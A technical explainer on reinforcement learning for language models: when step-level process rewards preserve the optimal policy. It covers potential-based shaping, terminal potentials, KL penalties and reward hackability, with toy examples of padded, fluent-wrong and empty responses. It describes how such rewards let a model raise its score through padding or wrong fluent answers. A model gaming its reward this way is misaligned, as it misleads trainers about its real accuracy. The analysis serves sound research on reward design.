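# When step-level rewards preserve or change the optimal policy of a language model

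## What are outcome rewards, process rewards and an optimal policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring the text it writes and making high-scoring text more likely. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the score is usually 1 if the program accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. This single score gives little information about which steps in a long solution helped. A solution that sets a problem up correctly but makes a mistake in its last line loses credit for its correct steps too, as Singh, Chen and colleagues point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026).

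Researchers have therefore tried rewarding the intermediate steps too. This gives the model more frequent feedback, but it also changes the training objective, because the total reward now depends on the steps as well as on whether the answer is correct. The highest-reward response is still a correct one under some designs, but under others it is a long padded solution or a remark that never answers the question.

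### Writing a solution as a decision process

Reinforcement learning theory studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats writing a solution as a Markov decision process. The state s_h is the prompt x together with the steps so far, (x, a_1, …, a_{h−1}). The action a_h is the next reasoning step. The new state is the old one with a_h appended, and the episode ends when the response ends. The policy π is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next step in each state.

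Only the model's choice of step is random. The current state and the step determine the next state, whereas a robot on a slippery floor can take the same action from the same position and end up in different places.

The definition of a step is a convention that varies between papers. Setlur and colleagues split responses at line breaks, while Singh and colleagues cut each response at five fixed token positions (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) treats every token as an action, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats the complete response as a single action. The choice doesn't affect which responses are best as long as only the final answer is rewarded. It matters once each step has its own reward or penalty, because if steps are split at line breaks, the model's output determines the number of steps.

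### Rewards, returns and the training objective

The outcome reward R is given once, at the end of the response, and is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. It depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that mathematical checkers can also misread a correct answer.

A process reward r_h goes to a single step, and people call process rewards "dense" when many or all steps receive one. Their sum over the response is the process total, G = r_1 + … + r_H. The usual design multiplies G by a process weight α and adds the result to the outcome reward.

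The return is the sum of all the rewards for a response. Theorists often multiply a reward that comes t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly set γ to 1 for language models, which makes the return R + αG. The reward-to-go from step h includes only the rewards from that step to the end.

The value of a state is the policy's expected return from that state onwards, and the action value is the expected return after a particular next step. The advantage of a step is its action value minus the value of the state, which measures how much better the step is than the policy's average from that state. If a model solves a problem 50% of the time from a given prefix, and 70% of the time after adding a certain line, that line has an advantage of 0.2 under the outcome reward.

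Training climbs the expected return J(π) by following the policy gradient:

∇J(π) = E[ Σ_h ∇log π(a_h | s_h) × (reward-to-go from step h) ]

Training makes each step more or less likely in proportion to its reward-to-go, which is the total reward from that step onward. Earlier rewards are excluded because the step cannot affect them. With only an outcome reward R, the reward-to-go is R at every step, so good and bad steps in the same response receive equal credit. Process rewards allow them to receive different credit.

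The gradient is noisy because it is estimated from a sample of responses. To reduce the noise, training algorithms subtract a baseline b(s) from the reward-to-go. This does not change the expected gradient if the baseline does not depend on the action. The expected value of the subtracted term is b(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σ_a π(a|s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

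Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

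Many training runs also charge the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, times a weight β. With every term in place the objective has the form that Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) use in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*:

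J(π) = E[ R + αG − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where y is the whole response. The KL penalty shifts the optimum by itself, even with α at zero. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e^(1/β), and no response that the reference model could produce ever falls to probability zero. The shift can be tiny in practice. At β = 0.04, the coefficient that Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) chose in *Math-Shepherd*, the factor would be e^25, or about 72 billion. Singh and colleagues train with no KL penalty at all.

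An outcome-optimal policy has the highest expected outcome reward among all possible policies, including those a given network could not learn, when α and β are both zero. On a problem that has a correct response, a policy is outcome-optimal exactly when it puts all its probability on correct responses. There are usually many such policies, because they can divide that probability among short, long, elegant and clumsy solutions in any proportion.

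### Where step scores come from

A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labelled steps to score each step of a solution, typically with a number between 0 and 1. The score's meaning depends on who or what labelled the training steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label individual steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A step is "neutral" if it is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, "positive" if it also makes progress towards the solution, and "negative" otherwise. In the main phase of labelling, people stopped at the first negative step in each solution.

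Two details of PRM800K matter when such a score is used as a reward. When Lightman and colleagues combined step scores to rank finished solutions, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, so a true but useless step scores well. The labellers also saw mostly wrong solutions, chosen because the current PRM rated them highly. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, yet 73% of the labelled steps were correct, which shows that a wrong solution can consist mostly of good steps. Neither detail was a defect for Lightman and colleagues, who used the scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

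Human marking is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues replaced it with sampling in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step, had a second model (the "completer") finish it eight times, and counted how many completions reached the known answer. The soft label is the fraction that succeeded. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeded and 0 otherwise. They trained their PRM on the hard labels.

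The hard label can give a weak step full credit. If the completer has only a one-in-ten chance of success from some prefix, at least one of eight attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^8, about 57%, and the step then receives the same label as one from which success is certain. Sampling also replaces human labeling with computation, but the amount of computation is still large. Singh and colleagues score each segment by the change in success rate across it, using four continuations per cut, and those continuations make up 91% of all the tokens generated in training.

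The two sources of labels measure different things. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correctness labels, as in PRM800K, from value labels, which estimate the chance of eventual success. The two can disagree because a logically correct step can lead to a dead end, and the model completing the solution may recover from an incorrect step.

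A strong language model can also judge each step, which is cheaper than human marking. *PRO-Step* (2026), a method for models that search for documents while they answer, uses such a judge and reports 84% agreement between the judge and the research team on a sample of 50 trajectories. In an audit with a frontier model, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 for answer steps but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate, but these steps matter most in a mathematical solution.

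### Four responses to one problem

Suppose a model can answer a mathematics problem in only four ways, and a PRM has scored every step. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Content | Step scores | Outcome reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, in two steps | 0.9, 0.8 | 1 |
| B | Correct, in six steps, most of them padding | 0.9 for each step | 1 |
| C | Wrong, in eight fluent steps | 0.9 for seven steps, 0.3 for one in the middle | 0 |
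| D | One empty remark, no answer | 0.95 | 0 |

The scores are all plausible. The padding in B is true, so a PRM that accepts neutral steps would not mark it down. C has one bad step among seven good ones. The remark in D contains nothing false, and Gao and colleagues observed a model producing many such empty steps in training.

The returns of the four responses determine the optimal policies under any reward design, because text generation is deterministic apart from the model's own choices. A policy assigns probabilities to A, B, C and D, and its expected return is the average of their returns weighted by those probabilities. The optimal policies therefore choose only responses with the highest return. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) contains the corresponding general theorem that, in a deterministic process, two rewards that rank all trajectories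 in the same order have the same optimal policies.

### Three senses of "preserved"

"Preserving the optimal policy" has three meanings in the literature, ranging from strict to lenient.

(a) The ranking of all policies is unchanged. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards equivalent when they rank all policies the same way, including ties. In the example, A and B must have equal returns, so padding adds nothing. C and D must also have equal returns, so fluency in a wrong answer adds nothing, and the correct pair must have higher returns than the wrong pair. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition. For deterministic text, it permits two changes to the reward: multiplying it by a positive constant, and potential-based shaping, a scheme of step rewards that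 Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999).

(b) The set of optimal policies is unchanged. A and B must still tie for first place, but C may now rank above or below D. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, use this sense but also require the added reward to preserve the optimal set for every possible original reward. They prove that, where the agent can choose which state comes next, an added reward meets this requirement only if it shifts every return from the same starting state by the same amount. Such a shift also preserves the whole ranking, so under this requirement senses (a) and (b) coincide.

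Without it, they differ. For a single known task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger family of reward changes that preserve the optimal policy. Roughly, the new reward can give each state any value, as long as the actions that were optimal before achieve that value and all other actions achieve less.

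(c) Every policy that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome reward, though some policies that were optimal for the outcome reward may no longer be optimal. A alone, B alone or both may have the highest return, as long as C and D have lower returns. In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state the condition for individual actions: after every possible history, the actions that maximise the process return must be a subset of those that maximise the outcome return. The condition fails even if a wrong response only ties with the best correct one, because a policy can then be optimal for the process reward and still give wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also stress that the condition compares cumulative returns, not the scores of isolated steps.

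Sense (a) implies (b), because a ranking determines what comes first, and (b) implies (c). Sense (c) is enough for someone who only wants correct answers. It may be the most useful of the three, because it allows a design that favours the short solution A over the padded B, which (a) and (b) both rule out.

A weakness of the lenient senses is that they describe only the end point of perfect training. Suppose a design gives a reward of 2 to any correct response, 1.9 to a fluent wrong one and 0 to an empty one. The optimal policies are exactly the outcome-optimal ones, so senses (b) and (c) both hold. But a policy that gives correct responses half the time and empty ones otherwise averages 1.0, while one that always gives fluent wrong responses averages 1.9. Training that moves from the first policy to the second raises the return and lowers accuracy from 50% to zero. Skalse, Howe and colleagues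 prove that if all stochastic policies are available and neither reward is constant, only equivalence in sense (a) rules out every such reversal.

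## Which added rewards are proved to leave the optimal policy unchanged?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, progress towards the goal earned a reward, and moving away from it carried no penalty. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it received a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

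The same fault appears in a loop of three states, Start, Middle and Near. The agent moves from Start to Middle to Near, where it can either turn back to Start or go on to Goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight from Start to Goal returns 0.99², or about 0.98, and circling forever returns 0.

Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each of the two moves that bring the agent closer. The direct ride then returns about 1.18, but circling forever returns about 6.70 because the agent collects both bonuses again on every lap. The optimal policy therefore never reaches the goal. The bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged here only if it is below about 0.015, and that threshold depends on the goal reward and the discount factor.

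### The theorem and its proof

The repair in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* is to charge the agent for losing ground exactly as much as it earned by gaining it. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell is that, for any Φ, every optimal policy for the new reward R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. It assumes either that γ is below 1, or that γ equals 1 and every policy eventually reaches a single end state where no further rewards follow.

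On the loop, let Φ be 0 at Start, 0.1 at Middle, 0.2 at Near and 0 at Goal.

| Move | Simple bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Middle to Near | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| Near back to Start | 0 | −0.2 |
| Near to Goal | 0 | −0.2 |

A full lap now adds 0.099 + 0.99 × 0.098 − 0.99² × 0.2, which is exactly zero. The direct ride also gains zero, so it still returns 0.98.

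The cancellation is general. Over T steps, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, which the agent cannot affect because it does not choose its starting state.

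The proof for single actions uses Q(s, a), the action value when the agent acts optimally after action a. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, it can move inside the maximum:

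Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The middle terms are F, so

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F. With γ below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal action value under the new reward. The shift, −Φ(s), depends only on the state, so the best action in each state stays the best. At Near, for example, shaping changes the value of going to the goal from 1 to 0.8 and the value of turning back from 0.970 to 0.770.

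The same shift applies to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum still falls 0.05 short. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the optimum in the strictest sense, (a).

The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, where they train a potential for simulated robot tasks. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images and judges which is closer to the goal. Its mistakes can slow training but cannot change which policies are optimal.

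The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result to work by Porteus in 1975. They credit Ng, Harada and Russell, who are usually cited for it, with re-establishing it and adding a partial converse.

### The converse

Under the converse, an added reward F that is not potential-based is guaranteed to change the optimal policy only in at least one environment, and it may be harmless in many others. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, reproduces the converse in full: if F is not potential-based, there exist a transition function and a reward R such that no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. The original abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes the same qualification, that other changes may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

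A bonus of 0.01 on the loop is not potential-based (with a potential of zero at Goal), but it leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the direct ride returns 1.00 and circling only 0.67. If the goal reward were 0.5 instead of 1, the direct ride would return 0.51, and circling would be optimal.

If F gives different totals to two routes from the same state, adding it changes the optimal policy for some original rewards. Suppose F adds 0.3 to one route and 0.1 to the other. If the second route is better by 0.1 under the original reward, the first is better by 0.1 once F is added.

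The 1999 converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. Someone training a robot on a grid may not know where the walls are, but knows that the robot cannot jump across the room. Such knowledge does not help much, because the theorem of Jenner and colleagues from the first section still applies when the designer can rule out many moves, as long as the agent might control which state comes next. Their proof covers endless episodes with γ below 1 and bounded rewards. They model an ending as a state that leads only to itself.

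A designer who wants a guarantee that the optimal policy is unchanged, without studying the task, therefore has to derive the step rewards from a potential function. Other step rewards need a proof specific to the task.

### The potential at the end of an episode

When an episode ends at step T, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the sum, and the agent's actions can determine the final state s_T. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

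Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the final move to zero. This only moves the problem back one step, because the sum then ends with the discounted potential of the second-to-last state. Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves the problem. The last move then subtracts the potential the agent has built up, which is why the agent loses 0.2 when it moves from Near to Goal in the table.

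The final potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This includes a language model's response that stops at a length limit. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it.

The rule matters even with a single goal, because a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can still change the optimal policy if the final potential is wrong. For example, the bonus that kept the bicycle circling takes this form if Φ is about −6.70 at Start and at Goal, −6.67 at Middle and −6.63 at Near. Every move then earns exactly what it earned under the simple bonus of 0.1.

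When γ equals 1 and every episode ends, any constant final potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, just as zero does, because it shifts all returns equally. When γ is below 1, a constant c adds γ^T c to the return of an episode of length T, so a positive c favours finishing early and a negative c favours delay.

### The same discount factor in both places

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, also require the γ in the shaping formula to equal the γ that the learning algorithm uses. If the formula uses a different value, g, the potentials no longer cancel, and each state between the first and last adds (g − γ)Φ(s) to the return, discounted by how late it occurs. If the potentials are positive, this term rewards the agent for staying in high-potential states when g is above γ, and lowers the return for each such state when g is below γ.

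Language-model training usually has γ = 1, so a designer who copies a shaping formula with γ = 0.99 from another field would add a small length penalty. The four responses from the first section show the size of these errors. In this example, the potential after each step is the PRM's score for that step, the prompt has potential zero, and the shaping reward has a weight of 1.

| Response | Outcome reward | Correct shaping | Final potential left at the last step's score | 0.99 in the formula, 1 in the return |
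|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.991 |
| B, correct and padded | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.955 |
| C, wrong and fluent | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.057 |
| D, empty | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Correct shaping leaves the optimal responses unchanged. If the final potential is not zero, the padded response B becomes the only optimal one, because its last line scores higher than A's. At a process weight above 20, the empty remark D would overtake B. The wrong discount factor makes A the only optimal response. Many designers would want that result, but the theorem no longer applies, and with a large enough weight A would fall below D.

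### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 proof takes Φ as fixed, but a learned potential changes as training goes on. Some researchers thought that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. They gave the potential a second argument, the time at which the agent arrives in a state:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

A state s′ reached at time t′ contributes γΦ(s′, t′) to the added reward at one step and −Φ(s′, t′) at the next. After discounting, the two terms have the same power of γ and still cancel, so every return from the same start shifts by the same amount. Devlin and Kudenko illustrated the proof by training agents with random potentials that never converged. Their result assumes that the agent chooses actions by comparing their values, as greedy and softmax policies do, rather than by the values' absolute size.

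The shaping reward must use the same potential for a state when the response reaches it and when the response moves on. If a program credits a step with a potential of 0.9, updates the potential function, and then subtracts only 0.6 when the response moves on, the response keeps an extra 0.3. Müller and Kudenko avoid the mismatch in another way, by recomputing the shaping rewards for all their stored experience after each update so that every reward uses the same version of Φ.

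If the potential depends on the action, the action values shift by −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions and so can change which action is optimal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reviews attempts to solve this problem. Wiewiora and colleagues showed that the optimal policy is still preserved if the learner adds Φ(s, a) back to the action value when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues later combined action-dependent and changing potentials in a method for converting any reward into potential-based form. This method preserves an optimal choice for the first action of an episode, but later actions may be suboptimal for the original reward.

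### Every change that is safe in one known task

A designer who knows both the environment and the original reward has more freedom. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, Skalse and colleagues catalogue the reward changes that leave various objects unchanged, including the set of optimal policies. They assume a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, endless episodes and a γ strictly between 0 and 1, and also require a potential of zero in terminal states.

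| Change to the reward | Same optimal policies? | Same best policy with an entropy bonus? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Yes | Yes |
| Moving reward between the possible results of an action, with its average fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | Yes | Not in general |
| Any other change that keeps the same best actions in every state | Yes | Not in general |

Moving reward between possible results does nothing for text, where each step has only one result. The last row is the broad family that the first section described roughly. The exact condition is that some function Ψ, the new value of each state, satisfies for every state and action

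E[ R_new(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. The bonus of 0.01 on the loop meets this condition. Set Ψ to 1 at Start, Middle and Near, and to 0 at Goal. Each move along the direct ride then achieves exactly 1, and turning back at Near achieves 0.99.

However, checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would have little need for step rewards. The condition must also hold for each problem separately. A step bonus that is too small to make a wrong solution optimal on one mathematics problem may be large enough on another whose fluent wrong solutions are longer.

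The entropy bonus in the table rewards the policy for varying its choices, and the KL penalty in language-model training has a similar effect. With either term, the optimal policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. For example, doubling the outcome reward while β stays fixed squares the factor e^(1/β) by which the optimal policy raises the odds of a correct response. Potential-based shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it shifts all returns from the same prompt equally.

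### Why almost every other proxy can be hacked

As the first section showed, a reward with the right optimum can still mislead training before it reaches that optimum. Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that only equivalent rewards avoid this, assuming a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

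Their summary post, *Defining and characterising reward hacking*, explains why with a simpler case, in which the true reward and the proxy never conflict and share a best policy and a worst one. The argument uses mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy earns the same true reward as the mixture at some λ = p, and the same proxy reward as the mixture at some λ = q. If p and q differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them is better than that policy under one reward and worse under the other, which is a conflict. So p must equal q for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

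A language model can form such mixtures by dividing its probability between responses. Suppose a proxy gives 1.2 to the short solution A, 1 to the padded solution B, and 0 to the wrong responses C and D. This proxy would never conflict with accuracy if the model had to give the same response every time. However, a model that answers with B 55% of the time and D otherwise has an accuracy of 55% and a proxy return of 0.55, while one that answers with A half the time and D otherwise has an accuracy of 50% and a proxy return of 0.60. Moving from the first model to the second therefore raises the proxy return and lowers accuracy.

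Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, and those policies do not all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy reward that ranks them differently from the true reward. This guarantee does not extend to the sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets still contain a continuous range of mixtures.

Hackability is a weak objection to a particular reward, though. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that are unlikely to occur in training, and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. The proxy that favours A is hackable, yet its only optimal policy always gives the short correct solution.

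## What does the proof require when the states are pieces of text?

A response only gets longer as a language model writes it, so the model can never return to an earlier state, and exactly one sequence of steps leads to each state. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a deterministic decision process with the structure of a tree. The agent in the previous section's loop can reach Start after collecting any number of bonuses, but a language model always collects the same rewards on the way to a given prefix, as long as the scoring rule stays fixed.

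This makes the shaping theorem simpler to apply to text, and also easier to misapply.

### Any step reward is a change in potential

Take any process rewards r_1, r_2, … and set the discount factor to 1. Let the potential of a state be the sum of the rewards received so far:

Φ(s_h) = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_h

The prompt has potential zero. This Φ is a genuine function of the state, because each state has only one history. The change in potential from one state to the next is exactly r_h, so every possible step reward has the form that the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell asks for. (With a discount factor below 1 the same thing happens if Φ is the discounted sum of rewards so far, divided by γ^h.)

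In the previous section's table, the potential was the PRM's score, and the model received the change in that score. Here the model receives the score itself, and the potential is the running total of the scores. For the padded response B, this total rises from 0.9 to 1.8 and eventually to 5.4.

When the states are text, the potential form alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved. With no discounting, preservation depends only on the terminal potential, which equals the process total G under this definition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general requirement for episodes that end, which is that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. The model chooses the whole response, which is the final state, so the leftover term must be the same for every response.

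Jenner and colleagues considered a test that an added reward passes if its total is the same over any two finite paths with the same start, end and length. If only one path joins any two states, every reward passes, and they note that the test can then be useless. A useful test for text has to compare responses that end differently.

### The criterion on the process total

If G is the same for every response to a prompt, every return shifts by αG, so the ranking of policies does not change.

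If two responses have different total process rewards G, adding the process reward reverses their order under some outcome rewards, as in the previous section's example of two routes. The process reward therefore preserves the ranking of responses under every outcome reward exactly when G is the same for every response to the prompt. G can differ between prompts, because the model does not choose its prompt.

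The requirement is slightly looser when the outcome is known to be either right or wrong. The ranking of policies is then also preserved if all correct responses share one total and all wrong responses share another, as long as the wrong total is less than the correct total plus 1/α. In that case, the process reward only changes the size of the gap between right and wrong responses.

*RED* (2024) describes a method that meets the criterion. It splits a reward model's score for a whole response among the tokens, and the shares add up to that score minus the score of an empty response. The empty response's score depends only on the prompt, so the optimal policy stays the same however unevenly the method spreads the reward.

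A proof can also reach a true conclusion without checking the end of the response. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) split a reward model's score r_C among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention to each token, and add these shares to the original reward. To show that the optimal policy is unchanged, they define Φ as the portion of r_C distributed so far, observe that each share is a change in Φ, and cite the 1999 theorem.

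The same argument would seem to prove that any step reward preserves the optimal policy, even one that makes a wrong response optimal. The attention weights sum to 1, so the potential at the end is r_C, not zero, and the response earns 2r_C in total. The optimal policy still doesn't change, because doubling every return keeps the responses in the same order. Chan and colleagues also use a weighted mixture of the shares and the original reward, which totals r_C. This mixture preserves the optimal policy even when the original reward has zero weight, a case their proposition leaves out.

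Rafailov and colleagues define two token rewards as equivalent if they differ by a change in some potential. On its own, this definition would make all token rewards equivalent, because the running total of the difference between any two is such a potential. Their theorem adds the missing condition that every terminal state has a value of zero. In their construction, the reward for a token is β times the log-ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model. Over a whole response, these rewards add up to the original total reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

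### How much process reward can a right-or-wrong outcome tolerate?

Few step rewards have a constant total, and a designer who only wants correct answers does not need one. If the outcome reward is 1 or 0, the best correct response earns 1 + α × (highest G among correct responses), and the best wrong one earns α × (highest G among wrong responses). A correct response therefore stays optimal, and no wrong one ties with it, when

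α × (highest G among wrong responses − highest G among correct responses) < 1

Under this margin condition, every policy that is optimal for the combined reward gives only correct answers, which is sense (c) of the first section. The condition does not guarantee sense (b), because the correct responses may no longer tie under the combined reward.

The step scores add up to 1.7 for response A, 5.4 for B, 6.6 for C and 0.95 for D. The highest total for a wrong response exceeds the highest total for a correct one by 1.2, so α must be below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, for a correct response to have the highest return. At α = 0.5, the padded response B returns 3.7 and the fluent wrong response C returns 3.3. At α = 1, they return 6.4 and 6.6, so C is optimal.

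The limit is 0.83 only if the model can write B. If it could write only A, C and D, the gap in process totals would be 4.9 and the limit would drop to about 0.20. So for a model that has not yet found the long correct solution, a wrong answer can be the best option even at a process weight below 0.83. On a problem where the model can write no correct response, G alone determines which response is best.

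If scores lie between 0 and 1 and no response has more than H steps, the gap is at most H, so any α below 1/H is safe for every prompt, even if nothing else is known. For solutions of up to 50 steps, this bound keeps the process weight α below 0.02, so the process reward has little influence on each step.

### A KL penalty removes the tolerance

The margin condition assumes that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest return. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability over every response that the reference model can produce. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so R + αG − β log(π/π_ref) must have the same value for all of them. Solving for π gives

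π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( (R + αG)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives this formula for learned preference rewards and for checkable answers alike, and adds that practical algorithms such as GRPO only approximate the objective behind it.

If G is constant, the factor exp(αG/β) cancels against Z(x) and the optimal policy stays the same. If G differs between any two responses that the reference model can write, the optimal policy changes, however small α is.

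*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) gives the formula in terms of log-odds. The log-odds of one response over another equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. A and B are both correct, so without process rewards their odds are the same as under the reference model. With α = β = 0.1, the difference of 3.7 in their process totals multiplies the odds of B over A by e^3.7, or about 40.

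The next table shows the optimal policy's probabilities when β = 0.1 and the reference model produces each of the four responses equally often.

| Response | No process reward | α = 0.1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and short | 50.0% | 2.4% | less than 0.01% |
| B, correct and padded | 50.0% | 97.6% | 59.9% |
| C, wrong and fluent | less than 0.01% | 0.01% | 40.1% |
| D, empty | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

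At α = 0.1 the process reward hardly affects accuracy, but it replaces most of the short solutions with padded ones. At α = 0.8 the margin condition still holds, and without a KL penalty the optimal policy would always answer with B. But B leads C by only 0.04, which is small relative to a β of 0.1, so the optimal policy with the penalty is wrong 40% of the time.

Lowering β restores accuracy in this case because it gives B's small lead more weight, but it also strengthens the preference for B over A. A small drop in β can be enough to make B more common than A. If the reference model writes A 100 times as often as B, then A, the short solution, is still more common at α = β = 0.1. At β = 0.08, the factor favoring B is about 102, so B becomes more common.

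Some training runs periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training to the optimum, each starting from the previous round's policy, have the same effect as dividing β by k. After two rounds, the odds of B over A have grown by a factor of e^7.4, or about 1,600. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but the true reward was considerably higher with resets than with a lower β, so the result depends on the path of training as well as its end point.

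Many recent training runs on problems with checkable answers avoid the issue by setting β to 0, as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) does, which makes the margin condition the relevant one.

### A discount in the shaping formula but not in the return

A designer can deliberately break the cancellation by using a discount factor γ′ below 1 in the shaping formula while leaving the return undiscounted. As the previous section showed, each intermediate state s then lowers the return by the process weight times (1 − γ′)Φ(s), which acts as a length penalty. With γ′ = 0.9 and a process weight of 0.3, each intermediate state with a potential of 0.9 lowers the return by 0.027, so a correct response could pass through 37 such states before its return fell below zero, the return of the empty remark D.

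*Length Value Model* (2026), which trains a model to predict the remaining length of a response, rules out such a charge by requiring the same discount in both places. It also requires the potential to stay fixed during training. For text, the potential only needs to stay fixed within each response, which is easy to ensure because a program can wait until the response is complete and then score all of it with a single version of the potential.

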